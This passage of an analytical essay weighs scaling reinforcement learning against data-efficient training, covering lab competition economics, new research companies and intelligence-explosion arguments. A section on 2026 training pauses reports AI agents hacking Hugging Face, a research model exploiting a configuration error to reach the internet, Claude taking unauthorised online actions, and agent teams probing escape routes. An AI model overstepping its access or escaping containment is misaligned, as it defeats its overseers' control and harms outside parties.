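Making nearly four times as many passes raised the multiple by less than a tenth. Using the ensemble also requires a full run of the model for each copy, and the best version at 256 passes had 128 copies.

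*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) supports the case for ensembles. A single model of fixed size did best after 9 to 14 passes over its training data, then got worse. Four models together predicted text better than one wider model trained with the same compute.

Looping also spends more compute on each token without adding parameters, by sending the text through the same layers more than once. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that looped models with up to a billion parameters needed less text and less total compute than ordinary ones when training used far more text than the usual rule recommends. But *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that looping was not the best use of compute on new text. On repeated text, a looped model matched the loss of a larger model with 2.2 times less compute.

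These experiments are small. Kim and colleagues measured how the saving changes with the amount of text, using at most 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves suggest that the multiple stays about the same with more text, but a frontier model trains on at least 6,000 times as much as they used.

### Improving reinforcement learning, or replacing it

The 12.9-fold saving would reduce a 50,000-fold gap between models and people to about 3,900-fold. Closing the gap would take more than four such improvements, each multiplying the last, and the savings from similar techniques tend to overlap. Mandal and colleagues trained their model on about half as many words as a person has encountered by adulthood, which allows a more direct comparison. After 960 passes, the ensemble answered 49% of the questions correctly in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science where guessing would score about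 25%.

The gap in the amount of practice is smaller. R1-Zero made about 70 times as many attempts at mathematics problems as a hypothetical diligent student, and a fourfold saving would reduce that to about 18 times. Alibaba's tenfold saving from on-policy distillation doesn't help in the same way, because the teacher model also needed practice.

Critics, teachers and error messages all improve RL without replacing it. The model still attempts tasks that someone has built, usually many times each, and in most cases a verifier still checks whether it succeeded. A replacement would have to let a model learn a trade from a few months of ordinary work, including from events that happen only once. Updating a model from a single written correction is a step toward this, but so far the evidence comes mostly from problems with a checkable answer.

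When developers find a training method that needs less compute, they tend to do more training with it, as they did with GRPO. Cursor also used its hints alongside large-scale training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it first trained Composer 2.5's base model further on a large collection of code, and Cursor's own training probably took most of the model's total compute.

For a laboratory whose compute grows fourfold a year, a fourfold saving is worth about a year's growth. If scores rise by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, as in Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, the saving would add roughly 10 points with the same compute. But it would do so only if it lasts at the laboratory's own scale, and the critic's advantage disappeared between 512 and 2,048 rollouts per update. Checking whether a saving lasts requires large test runs, on chips that are also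 needed for the next model.

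## Does competition discourage the search for other methods?

A laboratory that uses its chips to test a new method delays its next model, whether or not the test succeeds. If it succeeds, rivals can copy the method without repeating the failed tests that came before it. Each laboratory might therefore keep scaling RL and wait for another to find a better method, even if all of them would benefit from the search.

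### How much of the value does the finder keep?

The earlier test for funding research compared its cost, $R$, with $pV$, the chance of success times the value of success. If the finder keeps only a fraction $f$ of that value, the research pays only if

$$f\,p\,V > R$$

To beat scaling, $fpV$ has to exceed $sR$, where $s$ is again the return on a dollar of scaling.

In the earlier example, the programme cost $3 billion, success was worth $300 billion, and scaling returned $1.50 on the dollar. Suppose also that the value arrives evenly over five years, and that the finder gains nothing more once rivals have copied the method:

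| Time until rivals copy it | Value the finder keeps | Chance needed to cover the cost | Chance needed to beat scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $300 billion | 1% | 1.5% |
| One year | $60 billion | 5% | 7.5% |
| Four months | $20 billion | 15% | 22.5% |

With a 5% chance of success, the programme's expected value to everyone is $15 billion, five times its $3 billion cost. A laboratory that expected rivals to catch up in four months would keep only $1 billion of that on average, so it would expect to lose $2 billion.

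The table probably understates what the finder gains, because some customers won't switch back once a rival catches up, and a head start may help the finder make the next advance. A laboratory that halves its RL costs also keeps saving money after its rivals do the same, although competition may eventually force it to pass the savings on to customers. Fear of being copied should therefore do little to discourage quick improvements, such as better task selection. It should matter most for long, expensive projects that may produce nothing.

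Rivals can copy the results of scaling as well as new methods. If they copy both equally quickly, copying reduces the return on both kinds of spending and gives a laboratory no new reason to prefer one. Competition favours scaling only if rivals copy new methods faster than they copy the gains from a large RL run.

Competition could instead encourage laboratories to look for other methods. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that laggards catch up easily because data drives most progress, and they can extract data from a rival's model by querying it through its public interface. They can't extract training tricks this way. If he is right, a secret method could be harder to copy than skills that a laboratory bought with a billion dollars' worth of training environments.

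The history of o1 gives a laboratory less reason to expect that secrecy will protect its methods. OpenAI revealed almost nothing about how it trained the model, yet DeepSeek published a working method about four months later. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO before o1 came out, so it may not have needed much help from OpenAI's example. But even without the details, knowing that an approach works helps rivals decide where to concentrate their efforts.

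### What economic theory predicts

Economic models differ on whether competition helps or hurts research. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) argued that markets tend to underfund research, partly because inventors can rarely charge everyone who uses their discoveries. It also showed that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does, because some of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it was already making.

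Suppose a laboratory that dominates its market earns $30 billion a year, and a new method would raise this to $40 billion. The laboratory would gain $10 billion a year by finding the method, while a newcomer that used it to take over the whole market would gain $40 billion.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, pointed out that the dominant company also has to consider what happens if another company finds the method first. Suppose a newcomer with the method would earn $25 billion and leave the dominant company with $10 billion. Finding the method first is then worth $25 billion to the newcomer and $30 billion to the dominant company, which would earn $40 billion instead of $10 billion. The dominant company has more at stake because competition between the two would reduce their total profit.

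But this assumes that the companies know roughly what their research spending will produce. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Jennifer Reinganum (1983) showed that when nobody knows how long an invention will take, the dominant company may again do less research than a challenger. It still earns its old profit while it waits, so it has less reason to hurry.

In the patent race modeled in Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each company spends less the more rivals it has, but the invention still arrives sooner on average because more companies are looking for it. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) changed an assumption about how companies pay for research and found that each company spends more when it has more rivals. In both models, the winner gets a prize that the losers can't share. AI laboratories rarely have such protection, so these results apply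 to them only as far as secrecy can take the place of a patent.

The monopoly argument also applies poorly to AI laboratories. They have several close rivals and replace their own models every few months, so they have little reason to protect an old one. They have invested far more in the chips, software and staff they use to build models than in any one model.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how this kind of investment can hold back research. Hooker argues that an idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the basic ideas decades before they had suitable chips, and the chips that made large networks practical had been designed for video games.

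RL with many rollouts suits today's data centres because the chips can work on thousands of separate attempts at once. A model that learned continuously from one stream of experience might use the chips inefficiently. It would also be harder to serve many customers efficiently on the same chips if each customer's copy had different parameters. Hardware is much less of an obstacle for the methods in the previous section, such as critics and self-distillation, because they all run on ordinary AI chips. A laboratory that owns many chips also gains the most from a method that makes them more productive.

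### How long do leads last?

Leads in AI are short by most measures. Patel cites Epoch AI's finding that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei's estimate for Chinese models is longer than Epoch AI's for open ones, even though many of the best open models are Chinese. Either figure would put the finder's share in the lower part of the table.

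A short lead doesn't prove that rivals copied anything. Laboratories with similar chips, similar data and staff who read the same papers could make the same discovery independently within a few months. The result is much the same for the finder, but independent discovery is better for the field because it means that several laboratories were searching.

Short leads could also make the search for other methods more attractive. If scaling gives a laboratory an advantage for only a few months, a method that rivals couldn't easily reproduce might be its only chance of a lasting advantage. This depends on whether a laboratory can keep a method secret, and evidence about that is poor because outsiders only learn about methods that didn't stay secret.

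### Where the research compute goes

If competition had stopped laboratories from exploring, we would expect them to put nearly all their compute into the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that they put most of it elsewhere. They combined estimates of OpenAI's spending in 2024 with figures that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public in January 2026:

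| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI therefore spent about $4.5 billion on other research and development, more than any company founded to pursue other approaches had raised by early 2026.

But that work includes generating synthetic data, testing the current recipe at different scales and training models that OpenAI never released. Attempts to improve GRPO and attempts to replace it would both count as exploration, and the figures don't separate them. OpenAI's figure is also from 2024, before the race to scale RL had really begun, and it covers spending rather than computation. Research jobs tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending.

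The same figures show why copying is attractive. A rival that already knew what worked could, in principle, have reproduced OpenAI's 2024 models for about $500 million instead of $5 billion. In practice, it would have needed some experiments of its own, even if OpenAI had published everything.

If companies that are behind save money this way, they should put a larger share of their compute into final runs. Denain and Wu found weak support for this, based on three companies and with wide margins of error. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its video models are left out.

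Scarce compute gives laboratories another reason to look for more efficient methods. The previous section estimated that a method needing a quarter of the compute is equivalent to about a year of growth in compute. A laboratory that found one would benefit immediately, while a competitor trying to match it by buying more chips would have to wait for them. Even if the method leaked after four months, the laboratory would have had the equivalent of four times as much RL compute during that time.

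Competition doesn't seem to discourage research in general. It is more likely to discourage research that would take years and might require a laboratory to abandon much of what it has built. The spending figures don't show whether laboratories are doing a great deal of this long-term work or almost none, and outsiders may not learn about a project while it is under way. They knew little about OpenAI's work on o1, which began under the names Q-Star and Strawberry, until the company had a model to sell.

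### Why researchers left

Some researchers who wanted to do this kind of work have left the large laboratories. The account of Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's reasoning team and worked on o1 and o3, most directly supports the claim that competition drove them out. He told colleagues that he was leaving "to try and explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

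He later gave his reasons in a podcast interview, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises. He said that companies have to keep showing that their models are strong, both to keep users and to justify their spending on chips. He also blamed rigid teams, which make it hard to work on projects that span several of them, and very high pay, which makes researchers unwilling to risk their jobs on an uncertain idea. He thought all the major laboratories were improving the same technology and selling products that most users couldn't tell apart.

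Tworek wanted to work on new architectures and continual learning. He told another podcast that models have no good way to update what they know after a failure, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* reports. He had once expected scaling RL to lead directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, but he found it less powerful than he had hoped. He still expected AGI by 2029.

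This is one man's account, but it deserves some weight because he helped create the method he now considers insufficient. His career also provides a counterexample, since OpenAI funded the research that led to o1 when nobody knew whether it would work. Perhaps OpenAI took that risk because its lead was larger then, in which case growing competition would explain why he later found such work difficult. Or OpenAI may have become less willing to take risks because it had grown from about 30 people to a large company.

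David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo, is a weaker example. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) cites an unnamed person who said Silver wanted to return to the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI". Silver believes language models are limited by what people already know, and he had argued this on a podcast DeepMind produced. But nothing in Kahn's report suggests DeepMind prevented him from working on an alternative.

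Hooker also started a company, Adaption Labs, after working at Google and the language model company Cohere. She told Observer that she couldn't have pursued the company's goals at a traditional frontier laboratory because different teams would have handled different parts of the work. This problem comes from how laboratories organise themselves, and a laboratory without competitors could have it too.

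Departures are biased evidence. Researchers who get to pursue unusual ideas inside a laboratory have no reason to announce it, while those who leave to found companies benefit from telling investors that the large laboratories can't do what the founders propose. The departures do show that people can take a neglected idea elsewhere if someone will pay for the work.

### Who pays for other approaches

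Investors have put a lot of money into this work. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 new research companies, often called neolabs, that were founded over two years and raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product, so investors have been willing to wait for results, which Tworek thought the large laboratories couldn't do.

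Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, accounts for more than a third of the total. A further $5 billion from Nvidia raised its reported funding from $3 billion to $8 billion. The company describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but this description doesn't specify a method. Sutskever's interview with Patel suggests that he wants models to generalise as well as people do.

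Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's company, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed round. Four of the six "cofounders" it added came from DeepMind, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. A person who spoke to Kahn in January said the company's aim was "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a system that would learn everything from its own experience, without pretraining.

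Silver's approach is an alternative to language models, but it may not be data-efficient. AlphaGo learned by playing millions of games against itself, and a system that starts with no human knowledge could need even more practice than today's models. Silver is betting that experience will take a system further than human text can, and he could be right even if the system needs a great deal of experience.

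Adaption Labs works on something much closer to data efficiency, with much less money. Hooker and her co-founder, Sudip Roy, raised $50 million to build models that adapt continuously as people use them. Observer reports that they are also exploring "gradient-free learning", improving a model without the usual calculation of how to adjust each parameter. Hooker said that user feedback should change a tool's behaviour at once instead of being "lost in a vacuum".

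Richard Sutton is pursuing continual learning more directly at Oak Lab, which he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. They think the world is far too complex for any model or simulator to capture, so a learner has to keep correcting its approximations. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their goal as a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". If he is right, they would remove one of the main obstacles to learning from deployment, but a system that runs on 20 watts would need very different hardware from today's data centres.

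Yann LeCun, who has long argued that predicting text won't lead to human-level intelligence and that AI needs to learn a model of how the world works, founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta. Thore Graepel, another of AlphaGo's creators, was seeking tens of millions of dollars in September for a newer company, Metis Reasoning, according to PYMNTS's *DeepMind Alumni Draw Investors Beyond Large Language Models*.

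Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised far more for Discovery Loop, which has 43 employees. Its seed round was $1.2 billion, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. The company aims to build AI that can solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering, and it has already used AI agents to improve its own models. Such work could lead to a more efficient way of learning, but the company hasn't stated that as an aim.

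These sums look smaller beside what the large laboratories spend. At the $19 billion projected for 2026, OpenAI would spend about $52 million a day on research and development compute:

| Company | Reported funding | Time in which OpenAI would spend as much on R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adaption Labs | $50 million | 1 day |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 3 weeks |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 3 weeks |
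| Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion | 5 months |
| All 29 neolabs in The Economist's count | $23 billion | 15 months |

The comparison overstates how much the new companies can spend, since their money has to last for years and also pay salaries. Some of the 29 also aren't trying to replace today's methods. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, which raised $2 billion, sells a service for customising existing models. By contrast, Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

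Searching for other methods doesn't necessarily take as much money as scaling, though. Kim and colleagues tested their ideas for saving pretraining data on only 200 million tokens, and $50 million would pay for many experiments of that size. Finding out whether a method still works on a frontier model costs much more. Adaption Labs would probably need a much richer partner to do that, while Ineffable could afford a few serious attempts.

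The large companies also fund other approaches without diverting their own researchers. Ashurst, a law firm that advised Google, lists both Google and Nvidia among Ineffable's investors, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop. If Ineffable or Discovery Loop finds a better method, Google or its parent will own part of the company that found it. This gives Google less reason to run the same search itself, but it also means that a company with a large stake in the present method is funding the alternative.

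Google earns money from Ineffable in the meantime. Ineffable will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google's cloud service, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). So one of the best-funded alternatives to language models will use the same kind of hardware as they do. Hooker's hardware lottery therefore looks like less of a barrier for Ineffable, but this may also mean that investors favour alternatives that today's chips can run.

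### What the training pauses changed

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their RL because of what their models had done during testing and training. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which gives two reasons for concern. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that the unreleased model Astra might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended RL on models intended for release. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

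Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own RL after Claude took unauthorised actions on the internet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as temporary. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

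OpenAI stopped RL on its frontier models again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and it closed the several ways out that they found.

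Even if OpenAI's two pauses had stopped all of its RL, it would have lost only 25 days of training, or about 7% of a year's rollouts. Given the log-linear returns that Ord found in OpenAI's charts, 7% less RL lowers a score by about half a point. When leads last a few months, the delay itself matters more than the lost training.

RL has also become more expensive in ways that may last. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI now bars the models it is training from the internet. Agents therefore have to practise on simulated websites, which a laboratory has to pay for. Monitoring also costs money, and a laboratory planning a large RL run now has to allow for the risk of stopping halfway. All of this lowers the return on scaling, which makes research into other methods more attractive.

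A method that needed fewer rollouts would give a model fewer chances to stumble on something dangerous or find a flaw in a verifier. But not every data-efficient method has this safety advantage. A model that kept learning after release could change after the laboratory had finished testing it, and it would probably have to learn from the live systems that OpenAI has just cut off. Both companies appear to have responded to the incidents by spending more on security and alignment, and there is no public sign that they shifted money towards other ways of learning.

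Anthropic has since gone further by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable, and it wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

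Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the companies are. The same reasoning discourages a laboratory from taking time to explore. A rule that applied to everyone would reduce the disadvantage of waiting, because a laboratory wouldn't fall behind rivals that also had to wait. It might even give researchers more time to try something different, but it wouldn't stop rivals from copying whatever they found.

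Outsiders cannot confirm how much Anthropic lost by the delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that the company itself decides when the safety work is finished. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn. The post accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

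Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's six-week delay for safety. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. If investors will tolerate losing six weeks, laboratories may have more room for slow research than Tworek thought. But one day's trading can't establish that, and investors may react differently to a delay for an experiment that might fail.

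By December, OpenAI had been running RL on its frontier models again for two months, while Anthropic had not started pretraining its next one. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the safety work by January. In November, though, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had allowed METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff.

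## Could scaled reinforcement learning find the efficient method itself?

Scaling RL and finding a data-efficient method may be two stages of one plan. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the laboratories intend to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from little data. Under that plan, their current spending on RL would also fund the search for a data-efficient method.

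AI could help a laboratory find a more efficient method by letting it test more ideas. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one idea in a thousand leads to a much better learner. A laboratory that tests 100 ideas a year has about a 10% chance of finding one each year, while a laboratory that tests 1,000 has a 63% chance. If AI supplies the ideas and the code almost for free, the remaining cost is the experiments. At $1 million each, a thousand experiments would cost $1 billion, which the largest laboratories can afford. At $100 million each, they would cost $100 billion, and saving money on researchers wouldn't help much.

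Research could also speed up without producing a different kind of learner. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* distinguishes automation that speeds up progress with the present kind of AI from automation that changes the nature of AI itself. The plan needs something closer to the second.

### Forethought's argument

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case that the plan can work. It divides the future into three phases. Laboratories first scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. A "software intelligence explosion" follows, in which AI systems in a data centre rapidly improve their own software without waiting for more chips. Finally, the resulting AI learns thousands of jobs across the economy.

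Today's models would need millions of attempts at every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought argues that by the third phase, AI would have replaced today's learning algorithms with one that needs no more examples than a person does. A thousand people in each job, recording their screens and wearing cameras, could then supply 300 years of experience in four months.

Forethought argues that an algorithm developed on virtual tasks could also work outside the data centre. Trained models often do badly on unfamiliar tasks, but Forethought says this limit of a trained network need not apply to the algorithm that trained it. For example, a network trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm could learn either game. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot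 control. Similarly, human brains evolved for hunting but can learn string theory.

So wide transfer is possible, but these examples are all successes, and few people remember the algorithms that worked on only one kind of problem. AlphaZero also depended on exact rules, which most jobs lack, to play as many games as it needed. Recent results for language models have been less robust. Self-distillation lost its advantage over GRPO at programming when other researchers tested both on new problems, and the advantage of using a critic disappeared with larger batches.

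Forethought's proposed procedure would catch some of these failures. The AI researchers would develop an algorithm on one set of digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or a government's old computer systems, and revise it until it transferred.

Forethought also argues that the second phase doesn't need a growing supply of data. It defines software progress as getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and notes that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. The definition is sound, but forecasts of an explosion extrapolate from past progress, and it isn't clear what that progress consisted of. Forethought thinks a large part may have come from better data.

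Other writers tend to agree. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel describes a study of public pretraining datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which the data explained more of the improvement than the designs did. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Reed, who doubts that automated research would quickly lead to general superintelligence, thinks the record of purely algorithmic improvements is fairly weak.

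This is a problem for the plan. If models have improved mainly because their data improved, continuing that trend, even much faster, wouldn't necessarily produce a learner that needs little data. AI systems doing the research would have to succeed where human researchers have made little clear progress. Patel replies that the data improved mostly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. That makes it more likely that AI can take over the work, but better data doesn't necessarily reduce how much of it a model needs.

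### Slower, but still accelerating?

Forethought expects two obstacles to slow the explosion, the first of which it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI invents something better, no such material will exist for the new method. The AI might therefore fall behind human researchers on methods it invents, even if it matches them on existing ones. It could write its own tutorials and examples, but that takes compute, and models often learn less well from synthetic text alone than from a mixture that includes human writing. A laboratory could also avoid the unfamiliar method, but that would slow progress too.

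The second obstacle is data quality. Laboratories now improve it by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate good work. Once AI is better than the experts, the experts can't demonstrate anything better, and AI has to construct better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by building harder tasks. RL can already do this where a verifier is available. Forethought adds that data in many areas is already close to expert level, so if progress there hasn't slowed, this obstacle probably has only a small effect.

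It would be surprised if the two obstacles together more than doubled the length of the explosion. They also wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, it argues, because they make each step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose that without them each step takes two-thirds as long as the one before:

| Step | No obstacles | Every step takes 50% longer | The delay compounds by 50% at each step |
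|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 18 |

The middle column shows Forethought's case, in which progress is slower but still speeds up, and the last column shows a case in which it never speeds up. So the conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. Forethought gives reasons to expect this but no measurements. The paradigm tax could well shrink, since an AI that could learn a new method from a single paper would no longer face it. But the handicap could also grow if each new method is further from anything people have written about, or if better data becomes harder to check.

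More importantly, Forethought concedes that some software improvements work only when laboratories also train with more compute and data. It also concedes that if progress would be half as fast with compute held constant, the slowdown could "very plausibly" prevent the explosion. Forethought counts this as a shortage of compute rather than data, but either shortage would leave a laboratory stuck.

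Forethought also concedes that a lack of data may significantly delay the first phase. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research taste. If skills learned through RL continue to carry over poorly to other tasks, a laboratory might have to record its researchers' screens or build tasks for most parts of their work. Forethought didn't focus on this phase, so its argument about the later phases doesn't show that scaled RL can get through the first.

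### Doing a better algorithm's work by hand

AI might be able to compensate for inefficient learning without inventing a new algorithm. When something at work confuses a person, they notice, work out what would resolve the confusion and remember the lesson. A model could do the same by recording what it failed to understand, turning it into a task with a checkable answer, and training on that task with ordinary RL. This would take a lot of work, but AI labour would be much easier to expand than human labour.

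*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* calls a version of this "dreaming". After a session, the model would spend a large amount of compute building a simulation of what it had encountered, and then practise in it. The precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner who had played for the same time, because it plays dozens of simulated steps for every real one. It uses real experience very efficiently, although it practises far more than the person does. Patel considers dreaming speculative because a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game.

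The answer depends largely on whether making good practice tasks is one skill or many. The hopeful view is that a model only needs to know a subject well enough to set a problem and check the answer, which is usually easier than solving it. Training on that problem would then teach it enough to set a harder one. The opposing view is that the right lesson from a failed negotiation has little in common with the right lesson from a software crash, so a model that can teach itself programming may be unable to teach itself to negotiate. A model that doesn't understand a field may also fail to notice that its practice task rewards a trick.

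Even if the skill is general, the compute could be expensive. Mechanize estimated that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each training task. If a model turned five lessons into tasks every working day, 250 days a year, training on them would cost $3 million a year. That is far too much to spend on learning what one bookkeeper knows about one firm. The approach might still be enough to automate AI research, because a laboratory would pay $3 million for a better researcher that it could copy thousands of times.

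### Can a model practise research?

Reed objects that models get good at what they practise, and engineers still have to build that practice one skill at a time. He thinks greater data efficiency wouldn't solve the problem for most jobs, because the relevant data doesn't exist. There are many books about winning elections, for example, but no step-by-step record of someone doing it. Some information, such as what customers will pay for, doesn't exist until someone offers them a product.

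This is a good argument against expecting a model to leave the data centre already able to do everything, but it has less force if the model can learn quickly, because it could then collect the missing experience on the job. Reed anticipates this reply. He doubts that isolated AI researchers could tell a good continual learning algorithm from a bad one, since they would lack a varied set of real problems to test them on. Benchmarks can mislead badly here, and he cites a finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

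AI research is a partial exception. Laboratories have complete access to the real work, as Forethought points out, and can see where a model goes wrong. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, also observes that many research tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours, which is well within the range of current models.

In June 2026, Patel left open whether AI that learns inefficiently could solve the remaining research problems. He changed his mind because of progress in mathematics, where OpenAI says a model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in 88 hours. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

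Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a change improves its models, which it can test directly. He thinks much of the field's progress comes from combining known ideas and trying them persistently. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told him that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since many researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism.

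That example is easier to accept in hindsight. In 2015 attention was one of many promising ideas, and nobody could have known which combination would matter so much. Patel's argument depends on AI being able to try a great many combinations, so the compute needed for experiments still matters. AI could search very quickly if small tests identify the best ideas, but if an idea shows its value only in a large run, as some of the ScaleRL settings did, even a very capable automated researcher has to wait until enough chips are available to test it.

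### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Research accelerates on its own only if better models speed it up enough that the next improvement comes sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Whether research accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop.

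In a simple case with one loop, suppose that models that are 1% better raise research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes the next models 0.6% better. The product is 0.3. A 10% improvement then leads to another 3%, then 0.9%, and so on, for a total of about 14%. In general, a loop of strength $g$ multiplies the original improvement by

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

as long as $g$ is below 1. At 0.5 the multiplier is 2, and at 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and the improvement sustains itself.

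In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a back-of-the-envelope calculation with existing data that the loops weren't yet strong enough for this, though they seemed to be getting stronger. The futurist Ramez Naam similarly concluded in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple case above, that would put $g$ between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would add only 11 to 25% to any improvement.

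A loop too weak for an explosion could still help find an efficient learner, because the search may need only one success. But that success could make the loop much stronger, since AI researchers that learned quickly from each experiment would be better at designing the next one. A calculation based on past data can't rule that out or show how likely it is.

Well-informed people still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, thinks there is about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%.

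### What AI does in the laboratories now

Until recently, most of the evidence about AI's role in research came from the AI companies and their staff. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey about model use, because of the survey's small sample and framing, and because people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them.

METR's later investigation inside Anthropic is much stronger evidence. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes long extracts explaining how METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the current speed-up, though other causes likely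 played a large part in late 2025.

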